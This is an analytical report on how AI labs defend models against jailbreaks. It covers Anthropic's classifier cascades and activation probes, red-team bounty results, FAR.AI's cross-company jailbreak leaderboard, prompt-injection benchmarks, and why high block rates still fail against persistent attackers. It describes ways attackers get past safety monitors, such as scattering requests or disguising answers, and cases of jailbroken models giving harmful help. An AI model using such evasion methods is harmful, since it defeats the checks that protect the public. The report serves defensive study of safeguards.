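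### Refusals and computing costs in 2025

A classifier that blocks 44% of traffic is not commercially viable, so the team built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

It also added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The 0.38% figure and the bounty result come from different systems, though people often cite them together. When the team applied the improved method to the bounty's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. False positives were also more common for chemistry questions than in traffic overall.

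The practical version needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. Most of the increase probably came from reading long inputs, since the average input in a sample of Claude.ai traffic was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. This increase is expensive for a company that serves millions of people, and almost all of the money goes to checking harmless text.

### Two weaknesses with the same cause

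*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack found in further testing. In the first, attackers scattered a dangerous request among harmless-looking parts of a longer text, and the input classifier missed it. In the second, they got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request. Both worked because each classifier judged its own part of the conversation in isolation.

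Such disguises make questions harder for the model to answer. On a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Worse answers are less useful to an attacker, so this drop is a partial defence. But because the two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, the researchers thought someone could find an attack that reduced it less. OpenAI later found such an attack through an automated search of GPT-5.6, though in cybersecurity.

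### Reading both sides of the conversation

Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. It checks the request first, then checks the answer a batch of tokens at a time, using the whole conversation as context. A request split into scattered pieces tends to become recognisable once the model starts putting them together. A disguised answer is easier to recognise when the classifier also has the request that led to it.

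The change required no special training. Anthropic ran its existing type of input classifier on whole exchanges. This classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so checking answers became more expensive and the total cost of the safeguards rose by 50%.

The team then compared the exchange classifier with the 2025 design in another bounty with eight questions. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks whose answers to more than five of the eight questions scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 in the 2025 design. Four of those worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. Attackers found two in the exchange classifier, and one of them worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours.

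### A cheap first check

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a lighter classifier on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check that the user doesn't notice. But it must miss few harmful exchanges, since the second stage only checks what the first one flags. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its stored attacks.

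The first stage in Anthropic's cascade cost about one third as much to run as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is:

- first stage, on every exchange: 1/3 = 0.333
- second stage, on one exchange in ten: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100
- total: 0.433

The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or about 77%, of the total cost, even though each of its checks is much cheaper than a second-stage check. The cascade costs less than half as much as running the second stage on everything. At these prices, it would save money as long as the first stage passed on less than two thirds of traffic.

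Cunningham and colleagues report that the complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier rather than from the cascade. The new classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for everything else.

The first stage uses 77% of the compute and the second uses 23%, so the largest further savings could come from making the first stage more efficient.

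### The linear probe

For each token in a conversation, the main model already calculates long lists of numbers called activations, one list at each of its layers, and uses them to choose the next token. The system normally discards these numbers afterward, but they contain information about the subject of the conversation. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as its input.

Anthropic uses a linear probe, the simplest kind. Its formula is:

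pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here t is a token's position in the conversation, and pₜ is the probe's estimate at that token of the probability that the exchange is harmful. ψₜ (psi) is a list of the model's activations at token t from all its layers. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, that the probe learns in training. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It then adds b, a learned number that shifts all the scores up or down. σ (sigma) is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where e is about 2.718. It turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and large positive scores approach 100%.

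A probe that judged each token separately would raise far too many alarms, because one odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the raw scores over a window of 16 tokens. If zₜ is the raw score W · ψₜ + b, the averaged score is:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that 15 tokens in a row score −4 and the next one scores +8. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of all 16 is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. Harmful passages usually produce high scores over many consecutive tokens, so their average stays high. Much longer windows worked less well in Anthropic's tests, presumably because they dilute a short dangerous passage with the harmless text around it. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number.

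Anthropic also had to train the probe with only one label for each exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one turns dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, since it leads to harm half the time. Anthropic's training method gives the most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest and almost none to places where it is low. The probe can then give the opening a low score without a penalty. The method also heavily penalizes confident false alarms, which makes sense because a single one can cut off a harmless answer.

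The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The team tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the cascade's first stage and almost as well as its second, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mix using the same data they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result. But an equal mix did nearly as well, so the benefit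 is probably real.

### The redesigned system

In the final system, the probe checked every exchange as the model wrote, and sent about 5.5% of them to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model at the time. For those exchanges, the system combined the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. All other exchanges continued without a second check.

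The cascade sum explains most of the saving in compute. When the first stage uses almost no compute, the total is about 0.055 × 1, or 0.055 units, roughly one eighth of the earlier 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same eightfold reduction, and a roughly 40-fold reduction from the exchange classifier. Anthropic says the remaining compute is about 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

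In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That comparison is generous, since the two figures come from different models, traffic and methods of measurement. Cunningham and colleagues built their own copy of the old design, and it refused 0.073% of traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that. The cascade without a probe refused only 0.036%, so the final system uses much less compute but has a slightly higher refusal rate than that cascade.

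Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no technique that got the system to answer all eight questions. Anthropic kept the basic design for later models. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, still has a probe that reads its activations on every request and forwards what it flags, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

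### Probes at Google DeepMind

Google has also deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them, which used the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was long inputs. Probes trained on short texts performed badly on long ones, but training on long texts costs over ten times as much. Averaging over a whole document can hide a short harmful passage, while some other designs raised too many false alarms. Probes that score a text by its most suspicious parts worked better. One of these averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

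Google's cascade works a little differently from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a large language model decides the uncertain cases in between. When the cascade sent 8% of cases to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can change a model's wording more easily than its internal activations. But Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. These claims don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different systems and Google's probes read only the user's input. Still, Google's result is a good reason not to assume that a probe is secure just because it reads the model's activations.

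The paper *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026) found that probes detect malicious requests better if the system adds a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it. The improvement held on sets of requests that were not in the probes' training data.

### How much the vulnerability counts can support

Anthropic's main evidence that the redesign is stronger is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries from red-teamers.

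| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | Cost relative to the old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were as weak as the old design, it would still do this well by luck about a quarter of the time. The equivalent chance for the final system is about 15%. That system had only one vulnerability, so a second would have doubled its rate. We can't tell from these figures which of the three newer systems is strongest.

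Together, the newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer systems' favour only about 5% of the time, so there probably was some improvement. However, this calculation treats each query as a separate trial, while one person may send thousands of queries to develop a single attack. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced half of the test questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes. Those changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the lower rates somewhat more impressive.

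The evidence on compute is much firmer. The fall from 150% to 3.5% is far too large to be a sampling accident, and it was measured on ordinary traffic, so it doesn't depend on the attackers' skill. The safest conclusion from the table is that Anthropic made its classifiers use far less compute without making them noticeably easier to break.

The absence of universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it appears. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which concentrates on the cascade, states in its abstract that no attack obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. That is true of the bounty, but according to a footnote in the longer paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore missed existing weaknesses despite attracting 569,000 queries, and the final system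 was tested with about a third as many. The paper thanks the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions of the classifiers, but it gives no results from them for the final one.

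## How hard are today's models to jailbreak?

The difficulty depends mostly on the model. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated that, for about $58, an attacker with its software could find a universal jailbreak in one company's flagship model. The same method found none in two competing models, although AISI's experts had often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in one of them.

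Some outside testers count the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model, while others count successful attacks or estimate what they cost. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare such safeguards between models. Comparing models within one test is therefore more reliable than comparing figures from different tests.

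### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, without naming them. Expert red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed only 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known attack worked, but more than seven hours for the second, because they had to invent a new attack. That is roughly a 40-fold increase in effort, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

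Two systems are too few to give an average rate of improvement, and both are now outdated. The comparison also covers biology, one of the subjects that companies defend best. UK AISI saw much less progress elsewhere. By the time of the report, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some recent systems.

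A single model's defences also varied by subject. The institute often found jailbreaks much easier to develop for other harmful requests than for biological ones, and models answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak. One reason is that a company may build a classifier for a single subject and rely on refusal training for the others.

UK AISI found little sign that smarter models are harder to jailbreak. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

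AISI's later tests covered cybersecurity. It needed six hours to break GPT-5.5 in 2026, compared with seven hours in 2025. The shorter time may only reflect that cyber safeguards are harder to build, because much security work can serve both attack and defense. OpenAI changed its safeguards after that result, but a configuration fault kept AISI from checking the final version, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from that exercise how much the changes helped.

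### The same attacks on four flagship models

The number of hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model depends on the expert, so it is a poor way to rank companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four American companies. Their results describe the models as of the week of 13 July 2026.

The team started with 67 known jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. Its software can combine them in more than 100 million ways, and the team drew 1,000 of these combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500, choosing techniques that tend to work in practice but not tailoring them to any one model.

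The attacks were designed to get answers to forbidden requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were for technical details with little or no innocent use, and outside specialists reviewed that half. The other half were less technical but more openly harmful.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on all 72. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

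| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost of a universal jailbreak is roughly the total cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By this measure, the two strongest models were at least 240 times as expensive to break as Grok and 50 times as expensive as Gemini. Grok was weakest in cybersecurity, where a universal jailbreak cost about $24.

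Expertise helped a great deal against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But they mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that a company can use cheap automated testing to find where its safeguards are weak.

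A new version of a model does not always have better safeguards. Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3 and found ten expert-guided attacks that were universal in biology. They found none against Grok 4.5, so its maker had evidently improved the safeguards in that domain. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in the same test.

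Older results show a similar gap between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores on HarmBench, a test of how safely models respond to harmful requests, where 1 is the best score. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Grok 4 scored 0.40.

### How far to trust FAR.AI's ranking

Automated graders decided whether each attack had worked. Timm and colleagues checked them against 600 answers that people had labelled. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. The miss rate surely varies from attack to attack, but the totals for Grok and Gemini are still more likely to be too low than too high.

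Missed jailbreaks could also have made the strong models look better than they are, but a manual check offers some reassurance. People checked 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and at first labelled five as jailbroken. Judging by the team's final totals, a second, blind review overturned all five.

A more serious limit is that nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would have made an attacker more capable. The graders looked for instructions that were specific, relevant and seemed usable, but such instructions can still be wrong. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, and OpenAI's CyberGym result for GPT-5.6 fits that pattern. Still, the counts measure how often safeguards fail and provide little evidence about the harm that follows.

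Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security". He said that jailbreaks differ in severity and that Google protects its models with several layers of safeguards. His point about severity is fair, since the study did not test accuracy. But the study probably makes Gemini look harder to jailbreak than it is, because FAR.AI left out the more powerful attacks that adjust to a model's responses.

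FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it works with the companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests unreleased models for many developers. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes its work with OpenAI on GPT-5, and FAR.AI has also attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The two companies that came out best may therefore have already fixed the kinds of weakness FAR.AI tends to look for. Those fixes also protect against real attackers, but a tester who looks for different weaknesses might have found a smaller gap between these two companies and the others.

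### What "none found" means

Suppose a fraction p of the random attacks FAR.AI's software can produce would work against Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 of them all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% if p is 0.3%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work. In general, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

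An upper limit of 0.3% is low, but with more than 100 million possible combinations, it would still allow at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. The true number may also be zero, and the data can't show which is right. The $14,000 figure comes from the same data. If a universal jailbreak exists, a search of this kind would probably cost at least that much, and possibly far more. Some criminal gangs could easily afford $14,000, so the safety of these models depends on the real cost being much higher or on the company noticing the search and banning the account.

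More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same set of techniques. It doesn't cover an expert who watches how the model responds and thinks of something new. AISI's experts worked this way on GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks that the FAR.AI test did not, though they also had inside information that FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker lacks.

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI therefore tested the model shortly after Anthropic had repaired a serious weakness under government pressure.

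Partial jailbreaks are easier to find than universal ones. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained some potentially dangerous answers. This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding, since a handful of bad answers falls well short of 75% of a domain. A partial jailbreak may still be enough for someone who needs only a few facts.

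### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its results with a proposed rule for companies, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should *reliably* get a model to give usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. A company can meet the standard with defences that its competitors already use and have publicly described. Timm and colleagues recommend several, including independent filters on requests and answers, activation probes, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer.

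The standard is deliberately low, so a model that meets it may still be easy to break with better attacks. Failing is more informative, because it means the model has weaknesses that ordinary engineering could have prevented. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

FAR.AI calls the problem fixable, and the results for Claude and GPT partly support that view. Timm and colleagues say that these companies' safeguards appear to result from more than a year of repeated testing and repair. A competitor could copy the published designs quickly, but it would probably need time to find and fix its own mistakes. Companies may also train their models against the listed techniques, improving their scores more than their security. FAR.AI plans to revise the list, which should reduce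 that risk.

### Prompt injection and persistent attackers

Another public comparison included newer models. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it had developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. One of the other five tests prompt injection by giving an attacker up to 15 attempts to hijack a model.

The results vary even more than FAR.AI's. According to the news site iAfrica, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates for Anthropic's models were slightly higher. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

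Google had one of the worst results for jailbreaks in July and the best for prompt injection in December. Its newer models may have better safeguards, but the two tests also measure different abilities. Ignoring instructions from everyone except the user can protect a model from prompt injection, but not from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

The best models seem to have become harder to hijack. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest, reported in March 2026, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all. The December figure of 2.3% is much better, but it comes from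 a different test, and an agent that reads thousands of emails and web pages may face many more than 15 attacks.

The tracker also covers chemical and biological misuse. iAfrica reports that the safeguards against it weakened under sustained pressure, which is consistent with AISI's experience that experts usually succeed if they keep trying. iAfrica gives no figures, so its report doesn't show which companies' safeguards last longest.

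Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These promises matter because the large developers are also its customers. It is somewhat reassuring that Nvidia, its partner on most of the benchmarks, had the worst result for prompt injection.

### OpenAI's figures for Astra

By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold reduction.

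Like the refusal rate for Claude Haiku 5.5, these percentages don't account for the product's other safeguards, which can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of these requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the complete system.

OpenAI also chose the test requests, which may favour attacks it already knew about. Part of the improvement could come from greater general caution, because OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wants. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI made the model refuse more of the jailbreaks in its collection, but they do not measure how long an adaptive attacker would need to jailbreak Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor.

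### How quickly the rankings change

A security company's index suggests that Grok has become harder to jailbreak since July. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reported in August that Claude Fable 5 had entered its ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's result. A later ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts the newer Grok 4.7 third with a security score of 93.31, while Claude Sonnet 5 leads with 98.00. F5 sells AI security products and its attacks differ from FAR.AI's, so Grok's rise does not show that the newer model would meet the Minimal Standard.

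Companies can also change safeguards without releasing a new model. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a test of how models handle biology questions of varying danger. Scores changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies were adjusting the safeguards around their models. Testers therefore need to repeat their tests, because each result applies to a product on a particular date.

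A good result for one kind of harm also doesn't guarantee a good result for another. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, even without a jailbreak.

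### Does the weakest model decide?

An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model that will help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security therefore depends greatly on the weakest safeguards among the leading models. If Claude refuses, the attacker can try Grok. Anthropic's expensive classifiers would then keep the company from being blamed for the attack but wouldn't prevent it.

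The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, whose militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They used AI tools for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. They could easily have switched models when one refused a request, though their use of five products doesn't prove that they did.

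They would also have had many more than four models to choose from. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which dates from when GPT-5 was among the leading models, reports results from two tests of harmful biology questions. Only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions in one test, and only 15% did in the other. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects that if a major misuse incident happens soon, it will "almost certainly" involve a system without the best available safeguards.

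Switching models carries some risk for the attacker, because someone who takes the same forbidden request to four companies gives four monitoring teams a chance to notice. But the teams are likely to notice only if they are watching closely, and an attacker who reads the leaderboard can start with the weakest model.

Capability also matters, because an attacker's best choice is the most capable model whose safeguards they can beat, which may not be the model with the weakest safeguards. If no easily broken model can match GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser, Astra's safeguards still protect people, even if an attacker can easily jailbreak many weaker models. For a simpler crime, such as writing phishing emails, any of the weaker models will do.

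### Open-weight models

Many open-weight models refuse harmful requests when used as released. *aiXamine* (2026) tested how well models resist three kinds of automated jailbreak and gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, an overall score of 99.5 out of 100. Every closed model tested scored lower, including Claude 4.5 (98.5), GPT-5 (90.2) and Gemini 3 (70.4).

The score is a poor guide to how well the safeguards hold up once someone downloads the model. UK AISI explains that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals a developer has trained in. Whoever downloads the model can also switch off any separate classifier. If researchers later find a weakness, the developer can release a better version but can't fix the copies people already have.

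FAR.AI's own study shows how useful a jailbroken open-weight model can be. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write forbidden requests and sample answers, then built their marking schemes from those answers. They also had to use open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models frequently refused. The team did not verify that DeepSeek's answers were correct, so this doesn't prove that the model could guide someone to a working weapon. But a freely available model would attempt at least some of the kinds of answer that the tested companies were guarding against.

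### How much time strong safeguards buy

One reply is that open-weight models are less capable, so strong safeguards on the leading models delay access to the most dangerous abilities. UK AISI cites outside estimates from 2025 that put open models four to eight months behind. The *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year. In August 2026, F5 reported that the gap in capability was narrowing but the gap in security was not.

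UK AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability before attackers can easily use it. How much a few months help probably depends on the danger. A software company can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers get a similar model. Developing vaccines or protecting a population against a new pathogen is likely to take much longer, so the same delay helps less in biology.

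The delay is also temporary. As UK AISI points out, better algorithms and cheaper computing steadily reduce the cost of building a model with any given ability. More organisations can then afford to build one, and the delay ends once any of them releases it without adequate safeguards. Strong safeguards at the leading companies therefore only gain time, and the case for them is weaker if nobody uses that time to prepare.

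A second reply is to keep open-weight models from learning the most dangerous material. Before training begins, a developer can remove documents about, say, weapons production from the data. Someone who later strips out the model's refusals will then get little dangerous information from it. Unlike a classifier or an account ban, this protection remains in the downloaded copy.

Early evidence for filtering training data is promising. UK AISI reported in 2025 that removing certain harmful sources could prevent a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, but that nobody yet knew how precise or effective the method would be in practice. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report's findings, says that filtering can reduce complex risks such as advice about weapons, but doesn't work for simpler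 problems such as offensive text, because the datasets are too large to clean completely.

Removing knowledge from a finished model is less reliable than filtering it out of the training data. Help Net Security reports that a small amount of further training can often restore what was removed. Filtering should be harder to reverse because the attacker would have to supply the missing material, though a well-informed group might be able to do so. Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but a model that is good at writing and repairing software will probably learn much of what it needs to attack software.

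## Why can a safeguard that blocks most attacks still fail?

In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but other people had already found serious jailbreaks in both. A safeguard with a high block rate can still fail like this because the rate measures single attempts at known kinds of attack. An attacker can try many times and can invent kinds of attack that nobody has tested.

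### Repeated attempts

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that it blocks 100 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

If the company closes the account after five blocked attempts, the attacker has only five chances, and the probability of success falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, even though the safeguard still blocks 99% of attempts. To keep the probability at 4.9% over 100 attempts without closing any accounts, the safeguard would have to block 99.95% of them, cutting its miss rate from 1% to 0.05%. Catching and banning attackers can therefore matter as much as improving the block rate.

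But the 4.9% chance applies to each account. Someone who can open 20 accounts has 100 attempts again, which brings their chance of success back to 63%. Bans work well only if new accounts are hard to get, so stopping fraudulent sign-ups is an important part of the defence.

Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that failed once will usually fail again, so 100 copies of one attack are much less likely to succeed than 100 different attacks. But an attacker who works out why an attempt failed can improve the next one, and then the 63% figure is too low.

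Some published tests now account for repeated attacks. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures resistance to a persistent attacker better than an average refusal rate does, though the test leaves out the product's other safeguards.

Block rates against skilled people can also be well below 99%. While preparing for models that might help experts create new biological threats, OpenAI had red-teamers attempt six new tasks, and GPT-5.6's safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. If each prompt had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent ten would have about an even chance of getting at least one through.

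OpenAI replies that severe harm requires several successful steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, each step needs its own jailbreak, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 100 attempts per step, the chance of completing all three is 0.63³, or about 25%. With five attempts per step, it is about 0.01%. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because it can be reused at every step.

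Closing accounts after five blocks would also hurt innocent people. If a classifier wrongly blocked one query in 2,000, a customer who sent 10,000 ordinary queries could expect five blocks. OpenAI therefore sends accounts that exceed a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. Many people use its models through another company's app and share that company's account. The app's developer can attach an identifier to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the app's other users.

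### New attacks

A company can train and test its safeguards only against attacks it knows about or can generate. The attacker sees the finished product and can take as long as necessary to look for other attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against some of the strongest classifiers in commercial use.

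OpenAI's tests of Astra show that a model can resist old attacks and still be open to new ones. OpenAI tried the cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models, and none produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit writing. Systematic variations on those attacks failed too. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company then added protections against them.

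One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, counting only the computing power used by the model under attack. The attackers had inside information, as in OpenAI's earlier tests. Four private firms also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This result is encouraging, but it can't rule out kinds of jailbreaks that the firms didn't try.

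A fixed set of attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI used automated attackers to write biology prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8% of the high-risk prompts, compared with 97.3% for the newer Astra. Part of that gap exists because the attackers developed their prompts against Astra's predecessors. OpenAI reduced the problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of Astra's training, but nobody had yet spent months studying Astra.

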